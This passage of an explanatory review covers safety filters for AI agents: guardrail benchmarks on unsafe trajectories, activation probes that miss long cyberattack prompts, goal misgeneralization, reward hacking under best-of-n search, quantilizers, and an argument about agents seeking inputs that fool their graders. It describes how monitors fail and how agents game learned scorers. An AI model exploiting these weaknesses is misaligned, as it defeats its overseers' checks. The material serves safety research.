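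ShieldGemma's recall was below 10% on all three. Its figures are less comparable than the rest because it can't process long inputs, so the researchers had to test it by a different method. A filter with high recall can still be inaccurate. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, caught every unsafe trajectory in R-Judge but flagged so many safe ones that only 53.7% of its answers were right.

*AgentDoG* suggests that general models beat most of the guardrails because they are better at following a description of the task and because many guardrails had never trained on trajectories. Part of the gap may also come from differences in what the models were asked to judge. Models like Llama Guard mainly judge the last message in a conversation. In *ATBench*, a later version of the test, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the general models a prompt written for trajectories but left the guardrails with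 their own prompts where they had them. A chat guardrail might therefore be correctly judging something narrower than the whole trajectory, but it would still let an agent's unsafe action through.

Training on trajectories helped a lot. The researchers generated over 100,000 synthetic trajectories, discarded about half for poor quality, and trained small general models on examples from the rest. They measured the effect with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a model catches most unsafe cases and most of its alarms are correct. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's F1 rose from 67.6 to 92.7 on R-Judge, from 48.1 to 81.2 on ASSE-Safety, and from 57.9 to 93.0 on ATBench. The R-Judge result is better evidence of transfer than the ATBench result because the same process generated ATBench and the training data, although with different tools.

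Li and colleagues then released a harder version of ATBench with 1,000 trajectories, which were more than twice as long on average. AgentDoG's F1 fell from 93.0 to 71.1 on the new version. It still caught 88.9% of unsafe trajectories, but only 59.2% of its alarms were correct, down from 90.5%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 60% of safe trajectories, up from about 10%.

The new test seems to be harder for all models, so unfamiliar inputs shouldn't be blamed for the whole drop. GPT-5.2's F1 fell almost as far, from 90.7 to 71.8. GPT-5.2 was also one of the four models that labelled the first version, which probably raised its earlier score. Newer models do somewhat better. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the best 4-billion-parameter version reached 77.7 on the harder test, slightly above GPT-5.4's 76.7.

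### New hazards in new agent systems

*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends ATBench to two newer systems: OpenClaw, whose agents can send messages, run commands and delete files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both have hazards that the original benchmark did not list. For instance, an OpenClaw agent may send a reply to the wrong channel, and a coding agent may destroy files in the project it is working on.

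Chat guardrails missed many unsafe agent trajectories, especially in coding. Llama Guard 4 caught 60.0% of the unsafe OpenClaw trajectories but only 34.0% of the Codex ones. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 17.6% for OpenClaw and 2.0% for Codex. AgentDoG caught over 90% in both settings, and its overall accuracy was 87.2% for OpenClaw and 82.2% for Codex. Its advantage was greatest on some of the new coding hazards, where the general models became unreliable.

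That is encouraging, since AgentDoG was trained before the new categories were introduced. But Yang and colleagues used the ATBench generator to write these trajectories too, so AgentDoG may have benefited from a familiar style and could score lower on real OpenClaw or Codex sessions.

### The same hazard in a different format

A request to leak private data might appear as a chat prompt, a tool call in the middle of a trajectory, or a message from one agent to another. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether guardrails recognize the same problem in all these formats.

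The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 between 74 and 86 on four tests of ordinary prompts, but only 9.8 on ATBench. Its confidence was also less reliable on ATBench. Pham and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups decisions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was at most 8 points on ordinary prompts and 49 on ATBench.

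More specialized guardrails also had trouble outside their own formats. PolicyGuard 4B, which checks agents against written policies, had an F1 of 87.6 on a policy benchmark but 7.1 on ATBench. AgentDoG had the best F1 on ATBench (71.1), but its calibration error there was 33.6 points. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss many of AgentDoG's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that the encoder is at fault. When Pham and colleagues plotted the base model's internal representations, safe and unsafe prompts formed fairly separate groups, but safe and unsafe agent trajectories were mixed together. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full representation, so this is suggestive at best. They also searched for each case's nearest neighbour in the base model's representation, and it was another version of the same case only 3.0% of the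 time.

To fix this, they wrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and agent trajectories. One part of the training moves the encoder's representations of the same case closer together and those of different cases further apart. Another part corrects the model's confidence. It compares the model's confidence in its answer for one version with the average probability the model gives the correct label on the other versions. Training penalizes confidence well above that average, and penalizes confidence well below it less. They penalize overconfidence more because a person can review an underconfident decision, while an overconfident one may take effect without review.

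The resulting model, UniGuard, reached an F1 of 66.4 on ATBench with a calibration error of 7.9 points, and the nearest-neighbour figure rose to 43.1%. Removing the encoder training lowered F1 to 42.6. Removing the confidence training hardly changed F1, which was 66.0, but raised the calibration error to 26.4 points.

UniGuard's training data included agent trajectories, so ATBench differed from that data only in the details of its format. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle new tools or new kinds of hazard.

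### From generated images to real rooms

Robots need filters that can judge a scene and an action together. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous unless the robot moves the strip first. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained small vision-language models to make such judgments from 15,100 pairs of images and actions. All the training images were computer-generated.

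The 4-billion-parameter version judged 71.2% of new examples with generated images correctly, but only 54.3% of 329 examples with real photographs. Since the test had roughly equal numbers of risky and safe cases, 54.3% is not much better than guessing. Training had raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on generated images and 7 on photographs.

The photographs seem to be harder in general, because GPT-5.1's score also fell, from 69.1% to 55.8%, even though it had none of this training. People still judged 85.6% of a sample correctly.

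Choi and colleagues point out that models which did well on generated images also tended to do well on photographs, and they take this as a sign that the generated images capture the real risks. This is good evidence that generated images can be used to compare models, but it does not help much in deciding whether a particular filter is safe to install, because even the best model can be wrong too often.

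Some large general models erred in the opposite direction from ShieldGemma. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of the safe cases as risky. General models also overpredicted visually obvious dangers such as fire and sharp edges, and underpredicted crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. Choi and colleagues attribute this pattern to "perceptual shortcuts". A kitchen robot with such a filter might refuse to walk past a lit candle but chop salad on a board that had just held raw chicken. EMBGuard's predictions were more balanced across types of risk, but the researchers did not test it on a physical robot.

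### Probes on very long prompts

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations, or internal numbers, that a larger model computes while processing text. Probes need little extra compute because the larger model produces these numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. These probes screen users' prompts rather than an agent's actions, but the paper explains unusually clearly how a shift in the inputs can break a filter.

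Most of the probes trained only on short prompts and conversations, and Kramár and colleagues also set the cutoffs on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. This probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

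The averaging explains most of this. Suppose a request for help with an attack takes up 1,000 tokens that score +4 each, in a prompt where the other 899,000 tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe may detect the attack in individual tokens but miss it once the scores are averaged.

Using the highest token scores avoids that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cutoff, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of being flagged. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts.

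Kramár and colleagues had more success with a compromise. The probe they selected averages the scores over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
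| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Training another type of probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation remained hard to detect, even though the training data included some.

The best overall results came from using a probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, although the margin of error was wide. This only works if the probe is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A probe that averages over a million tokens could be quite confident that a long attack is harmless, and the larger model would then never check it. Google has used the findings in deploying probes for Gemini.

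### Keeping the skill but losing the goal

Agents can also learn shortcuts about what they are supposed to achieve. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, whereas in an ordinary failure of skill it gets stuck or does nothing useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure.

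A well-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was probably easier to learn.

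In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this choice wrong, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. Training left the goal undetermined, like the weight b in the mug filter.

A filter may not catch these errors. Running past the coin to the end of the level is feasible, so a feasibility estimator would pass it. A value model might pass it too. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, a value model that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. Used as a filter, that critic could have approved running past the coin.

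More varied training helps, but the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, the problem shrank greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent went for coins wherever they were. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location.

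Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary trained agent often ran straight past the coin, yet it still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case expected regret instead of maximizing their average reward. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Suppose an agent is trained to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner gets 99% of the possible reward, so correcting it would barely raise the average. But its regret is as high as it can be in the other 1% of levels, so a method that minimizes worst-case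 expected regret will concentrate on those levels.

The method provably prevents this kind of misgeneralization when training is idealized. In experiments with real training, it made the problem rarer, but some agents still went to the corner. The method also needs training levels where the cheese is outside the corner, and a developer who has not noticed that the cheese is always in the corner may not create any.

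## Why choosing the best-scoring option finds the filter's mistakes

The error rates so far measure how often a filter misjudges a single input. But an agent may generate dozens of proposals and act on the one with the highest score, which can turn a small average error rate into a large chance of acting on a mistake.

### Twenty proposals instead of one

As an illustration, suppose 8% of a planner's proposals are infeasible, and its filter passes 10% of the infeasible proposals and 95% of the feasible ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the filter passes 80 infeasible ones and 8,740 feasible ones, so about 0.9% of the accepted proposals are infeasible, a rate most developers would be happy with.

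Suppose the planner generates 20 independent proposals for each decision. Each has a 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 chance of being infeasible and passing the filter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. With 100 proposals it is about 55%.

How often the agent acts on an infeasible proposal that the filter has accepted depends on how it chooses. If it picks at random from the accepted proposals, it picks an infeasible one about 0.9% of the time, however many proposals it generates. If it picks the best-scoring one and the infeasible ones always score highest, it picks an infeasible one 15% of the time with 20 proposals and 55% of the time with 100.

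Infeasible proposals often look attractive because no real constraint limits them. For example, a robot might be looking for the fastest way to get boiling water. The kettle takes three minutes, but a boiling-water tap that doesn't exist would take ten seconds.

The numbers get much worse if the agent moves somewhere unfamiliar, where the generator may hallucinate more and the filter may catch less.

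| | Familiar setting | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are infeasible | 8% | 30% |
| Infeasible proposals that the filter passes | 10% | 50% |
| Accepted proposals that are infeasible | 0.9% | 18% |
| Chance that at least one of 20 gets through | 15% | 96% |

Real proposals are correlated. A generator that has invented a tap may mention it in most of the 20 proposals. Infeasible proposals then get past the filter in fewer decisions than if the proposals were independent, but when one does, generating more proposals is unlikely to help.

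### The optimizer's curse

Ranking has a similar problem even if the filter is right on average. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006).

Let option i have a true value μᵢ and an estimated value Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ averages zero. The agent chooses the option c with the highest estimate, while the best option is really b. Since c has the highest estimate, V_c is at least as large as V_b. Taking averages,

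E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c]

When an agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if each option's estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with three options that are all worth zero and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2.

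The overestimate shrinks as the gaps between the options' true values grow. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for three evenly spaced options. With a gap of one standard deviation between each option and the next, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper had put the overestimate at 0.22 for a gap of one, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported.

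An agent can overestimate an option and still be right to choose it. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse lies in expecting too much of the chosen option. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Unequal noise does change the choice. Suppose the true values of all proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and the filter's error on proposal i is also normal, with variance σᵢ². The scores then have variance τ² + σᵢ². Noisier proposals therefore have more widely spread scores and take more of the places at the top (and at the bottom, where nobody looks). For a proposal with score v, the expected true value is

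E[μᵢ | Vᵢ = v] = v × τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)

Let τ be 1, and let σ be 0.5 for familiar proposals and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar proposal is then about 13 times as likely as a familiar one to score above 3. But at a score of 3, the expected true value is 2.4 for a familiar proposal and only 0.9 for an unfamiliar one.

Filters tend to make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, so choosing the highest score favours OOD proposals. Smith and Winkler propose correcting the scores before ranking them, using a formula like the one above. This requires knowing how large the error is for each proposal, but when a filter is confidently wrong about a cast-iron pot, its output doesn't show that the error is large.

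### When more search makes things worse

With only the noise described above, searching harder would still help, just less than the scores suggest. In practice, the result can get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. They did this with best-of-n sampling, in which a generator writes n answers and the highest-scoring one is kept, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a result called overoptimization or reward hacking.

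They measured the amount of search by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the generator's usual answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which is about 2 for 20 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward for best-of-n follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α measures the initial benefit of searching and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d).

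Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution inputs, on which a shortcut such as preferring longer answers can stop working. Ordinary noise can't explain it, because if noise were the only cause, the true reward would keep rising with the score. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. A larger generator gained less from the search but did not overoptimize more.

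Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, the true reward in best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows. This rules out a second peak, so a developer who can measure the true reward doesn't have to search far beyond the first. The theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout, although the paper calls the result the "inevitability" of reward hacking.

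Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found large drops in accuracy on reasoning problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks further from the reward model's strengths, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

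These experiments all used chat answers or reasoning problems. The mathematics isn't specific to text, but the peak might come much earlier or much later for an agent's proposals.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A pessimistic filter lowers its score when it is uncertain. Yu and colleagues trained a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal numbers for ordinary answers. The network should do this well for answers like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its error can serve as a penalty:

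pessimistic score = reward model's score − λ × (prediction error)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network trained only on school mathematics, so the other two tests were out of distribution for it as well. Each cell of the table gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
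| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. But ignoring the reward model worked even better on the two harder ones, so subtracting a penalty can't fully correct a score that has become misleading.

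Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the original score, and the two can run at the same time. Larger versions of the second network reproduced the reward model's scores more accurately but gave worse final results, apparently because they could also reproduce the scores for unusual answers.

The more serious problem is that the penalty measures how typical an answer is, which can differ from how good it is. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. The penalty could also push down a clever but unusual plan. A plan to fetch a teapot from a kitchen shelf is entirely typical, so the penalty might not push it down even when the household's teapot is missing.

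An ensemble is a group of filters trained separately. The agent can use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If the filters' errors have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k filters has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Ten filters cut the variance by 90% if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 45% if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of filters can cut it by more than half. Either way, all ten have to score every proposal. Filters that share a base model or training data probably have highly correlated errors, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop seemed to.

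Ensembles of reward models seem to be only a partial remedy. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues with the subtitle "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Khalaf and colleagues write that earlier remedies, including ensembles, have had varying success and require extra resources.

### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer proposals. In the worked example, the chance that at least one infeasible proposal passes the filter falls from 15% with 20 proposals to 4% with 5. However, the agent will sometimes miss the best plan.

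The agent can also choose less greedily by using soft best-of-n, where the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e^(λr) and r is the answer's score. When λ is 0 the agent picks at random, and when λ is very large it always picks the highest-scoring answer. Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the best λ, or the best n. In a simulation where the filter was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 answers to choose from.

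However, their algorithm needs a sample of true scores. A developer might get these from people or a more expensive model, but the right setting for one kitchen could be wrong for another.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence to keep the generator from moving too far from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better true reward for a given amount of movement.

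How much search is reasonable depends on how much the filter has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers in the filter's training data, p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the current request, and σ is the spread of true quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant on average. The filter has no information about any other answers, so more search can't help beyond that point.

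Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores and much smaller models as filters. The best achievable gain rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only 40%. For the smallest filter, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of slow growth. The researchers found the peak gain by looking at the true scores, which a working agent can't do.

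Taken literally, the theory suggests that n should be of the same order as the number of relevant training comparisons. A robot whose filter was trained on only a few comparisons involving induction hobs shouldn't generate thousands of plans for using one. This is only a rough guide, because real filters can generalize between similar answers and can be wrong in ways the simplified model leaves out.

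### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the actions from some base distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of trying to choose the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her employer at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized it in *New paper* (2015).

The attraction is a guarantee. Picking from the top q makes each of those actions 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution and rules out the rest. If no action can have a negative cost, then

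expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If a person would cause a fire in 1 of 10,000 attempts at making tea, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of that person's actions would cause a fire in at most 1 of 1,000 attempts. This holds even if the filter gives its highest scores to the actions that cause fires.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. The chosen proposal is one of n draws, so the chance that it is a bad one that passed the filter is at most n times the chance for a single draw. In the worked example, that is 20 × 0.8% = 16%, just above the exact figure of 15%. A quantilizer's advantage is that its limit does not grow when the agent generates more proposals.

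The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution rarely produces mistakes that the filter misses. *When to use quantilization* gives the reasoning for human demonstrations: a teacher may forget to list some failures in the reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. A language model that often hallucinates can break this condition, because it can
 frequently make a mistake that the filter doesn't detect. If 0.9% of accepted proposals are infeasible, then at most 9% of the top-scoring 10% can be infeasible. If 18% are infeasible, as in the unfamiliar setting, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

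According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. They also give up some performance by design, since a random choice from the top 10% will usually be worse than the best option when the filter is right.

### Should an agent optimize a learned grader?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that it is a mistake to build an agent whose aim is to find the plan that a grader scores highest. Such an agent has a reason to look for adversarial inputs, which are inputs that make a model give the wrong answer. For instance, if the grader is a simulation of a person, the best-scoring plan might manipulate the simulated person into approving it. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands this kind of search, because the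 number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

His alternative is an agent that has the right values itself. An agent that wants diamonds would avoid a plan that fools it into expecting diamonds, since that plan produces none, but an agent that wants a high score from a diamond grader has no such reason to avoid a plan that fools the grader.

A commenter on the essay replied that planning is useful, so someone will have to find a way to get its benefits safely. Turner answered that he doesn't object to planning, only to designs that make an agent optimize a grader's output instead of what the grader is supposed to measure.

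A harder objection is that any agent that compares plans has to evaluate them, and its evaluation can also be wrong. It may want to avoid fooling itself, but it can only avoid the errors it recognizes. Its designers still have to give it the right values, which may be as hard as building a good grader. Turner's distinction partly survives, since an agent that finds an error by accident is less dangerous than one that searches for errors. But nobody yet knows how to give an agent values reliably enough to do without filters.

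The argument also applies much more strongly to some filters than to others. Suppose a plan that fools the filter turns up once in a million proposals. An agent that picks the best of 20 will choose such a plan in at most 1 of 50,000 decisions, because it can only pick plans that the generator proposes. That limit no longer holds if reinforcement learning trains the generator to get high scores from the filter, because training can make the plan common.

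*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that a helper model is more likely to be exploited if it provides the main system's training signal than if the main system's training is largely independent of the helper's output. Developers who train a generator against one filter would therefore benefit from keeping a different filter out of training and using it only to check proposals.

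## Learning to reject goals that cannot be reached

Zhao and colleagues designed a feasibility estimator, which they call an evaluator, that is not used to train the generator. They tested it almost entirely in small grid games, where they could calculate the right answer for every target and measure the evaluator's errors exactly.

### How imagined states mislead a planner

Some agents plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of an action. To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so one mistake leads to more. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) proposed hallucinated replay, which adds the model's own flawed predictions to its training data so it learns to give sensible output even when its input is wrong. In several examples, agents planned well with models trained this way but failed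 badly with models trained only on real experience.

A wrong prediction can do harm even when the agent looks only one step ahead. Agents that use Dyna, a design from 1990, learn from real moves and also from moves that a world model simulates. Such an agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each move, real or simulated, it applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

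where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a move therefore shifts toward the value of the state it leads to. If that state doesn't exist, no real move can ever correct its value, which depends on how the network started out and how it generalizes.

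*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with Borderworld, a grid with a border that the agent can't enter. Moving west takes the agent one square west almost everywhere, so a learned model will probably predict the same result next to the western border, which puts the simulated agent inside the border.

Suppose γ is 0.9, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and unvisited states start with a value of 1. Heading for the goal from five steps away is then worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But repeated simulated moves into the border push the value of going west toward 0.9, so the agent walks into the wall. Real attempts lower that value, and further simulated moves raise it again.

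Jafferjee and colleagues doubt that more accurate models will solve this problem. They instead run the model backward. The model predicts which state came before a real one, and the agent updates the predicted state's value toward the real state's value. A wrong prediction then mainly affects the value of a state that doesn't exist.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024), the later version of this work, compares the backward method with three older versions of Dyna. With an imperfect model, only the older versions failed in Borderworld. The same pattern appeared in three standard test environments. One difficulty is that the agent's probable previous state depends on its behavior, so the right prediction changes as the agent learns. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided part of this problem by collecting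 the model's data under a fixed policy.

Running the model backward protects the agent's value estimates, but it doesn't help an agent that uses imagined states as subgoals, because that agent still has to decide whether to pursue them.

### What a target is worth

Zhao and colleagues use the word "target" for both an imagined next state and a distant subgoal. A target g stands for a set of states, and a test h(s, g) equals 1 if state s belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. For example, the target "hot water in the kettle" covers many states of the kitchen, since it doesn't matter where the owner is standing.

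The agent stops pursuing the target when the test first equals 1, after D steps, or when the time limit τ runs out, so

value of g = reward along the way + γ^min(D, τ) × V(state where the agent ends up)

where V is the value of continuing from that state. If the target is infeasible, the agent ends up somewhere else. A planner that assumes success still uses the value of the target, and Zhao and colleagues call the resulting plan delusional. In the tea example, the planner would credit the robot with the value of holding a teapot when it will actually be standing in front of an empty shelf.

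### Never possible, or impossible from here

The main test game, SwordShieldMonster, takes place on a grid with randomly placed lava. The agent moves one square at a time and has to collect a sword and a shield before it approaches the monster. Touching lava ends the game, and so does approaching the monster without both items. The agent can't drop items, so after picking one up it can no longer reach any state in which it lacks that item.

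Zhao and colleagues sort targets that consist of a single state into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example in the game |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | The agent can reach the state from here under some policy | Standing next to the shield, with a safe path to it |
| G.1 | The state does not exist in the game | A grid with no agent on it |
| G.2 | The state exists, but the agent can't reach it from here | Having no sword, when the agent has already picked it up |

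Some G.1 targets are less absurd than a grid with no agent. For example, the generator may propose a state in which lava surrounds the agent. G.2 targets, such as the unopened tea bag, are harder to spot because they describe real states.

When a target covers several states, only the reachable ones affect whether it is feasible. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing all the G.1 and G.2 states from a target leaves its feasibility unchanged. A target is therefore infeasible only if every state in it is infeasible, and a loosely defined target does no harm just by including some impossible states.

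### Learning the number of steps

The evaluator learns how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. For each move from s to s′, it applies the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

with two exceptions. If s′ passes the test h, the agent has arrived and D(s′, g) is 0. If s′ ends the game without passing the test, D(s′, g) is infinite.

In a corridor with the shield at the end, the square next to the shield gets a distance of 1 + 0 = 1, the square before it gets 1 + 1 = 2, and so on back along the corridor. If the target doesn't exist and the evaluator's estimate starts at 3 everywhere, one round of updates raises it to 4 and the next raises it to 5. No state ever passes the test for reaching the target, so the estimate keeps rising without anyone having to label the target as impossible.

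The rule also works on moves the agent made while pursuing a different goal, so the evaluator can learn from anything the agent does.

The evaluator outputs a histogram of distances to the target, using a method from earlier work on reinforcement learning. An average distance would be a poor output because it is infinite even when the agent reaches the target in two steps half the time and never reaches it otherwise. In the experiments, the histogram had 16 bins, one for each number of steps from 1 to 15 and a last one for everything beyond.

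The feasibility for any time limit the histogram covers is the sum of the bins up to that limit. Suppose the histogram gives a probability of 0.6 to three steps, 0.3 to five steps and 0.1 to the last bin. The estimated chance of reaching the target is then zero within two steps, 60% within three or four, and 90% within five. The same network can therefore be used both with Dyna, which needs the one-step estimate, and with a planner that sets distant subgoals.

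However, the last bin includes both impossible targets and distant ones, such as a target 20 steps away. A 12-by-12 grid, the main size in the experiments, is large enough for targets to be that far away. A planner may still reach a distant target by way of nearer ones.

### Why achieved goals are not enough

The evaluator also needs suitable training data. An agent in a field of lava may rarely reach the target it chose, so its record would contain few successes. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, creates successful examples from the same record by replacing the original target of a past move with a state that the agent did reach. If a robot sets out for the teapot and ends up at the sink, the record becomes an example of how to reach the sink.

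There are two common ways to choose the new target. FUTURE takes it from later in the same episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. EPISODE takes it from anywhere in the same episode.

With FUTURE, the agent went on to reach every target in the training data, so hallucinated targets are out-of-distribution for the evaluator. Training doesn't determine the evaluator's output for them, just as it doesn't determine the weight b in the mug filter. A larger training set built with FUTURE would also lack hallucinated targets.

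EPISODE is somewhat better because it includes earlier states, some of which the agent can't return to. But it contains no G.1 targets, and it misses any G.2 target that didn't occur in that episode. If episodes are short, both methods also leave out distant targets, so the evaluator may wrongly reject reachable ones.

### Training on targets the agent did not reach

Zhao and colleagues add two more ways to choose the new target. The first, GENERATE, uses a target proposed by the generator. If the target is impossible to reach, the update rule gradually raises its estimated distance. If it is reachable, the estimate settles near the correct value. The generator produces these targets while the evaluator trains, so the evaluator's data keep up with changes in the generator, but this requires more computation from the generator.

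Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Talvitie's hallucinated replay, which trains a world model on its own mistakes. GENERATE trains the filter on the generator's mistakes.

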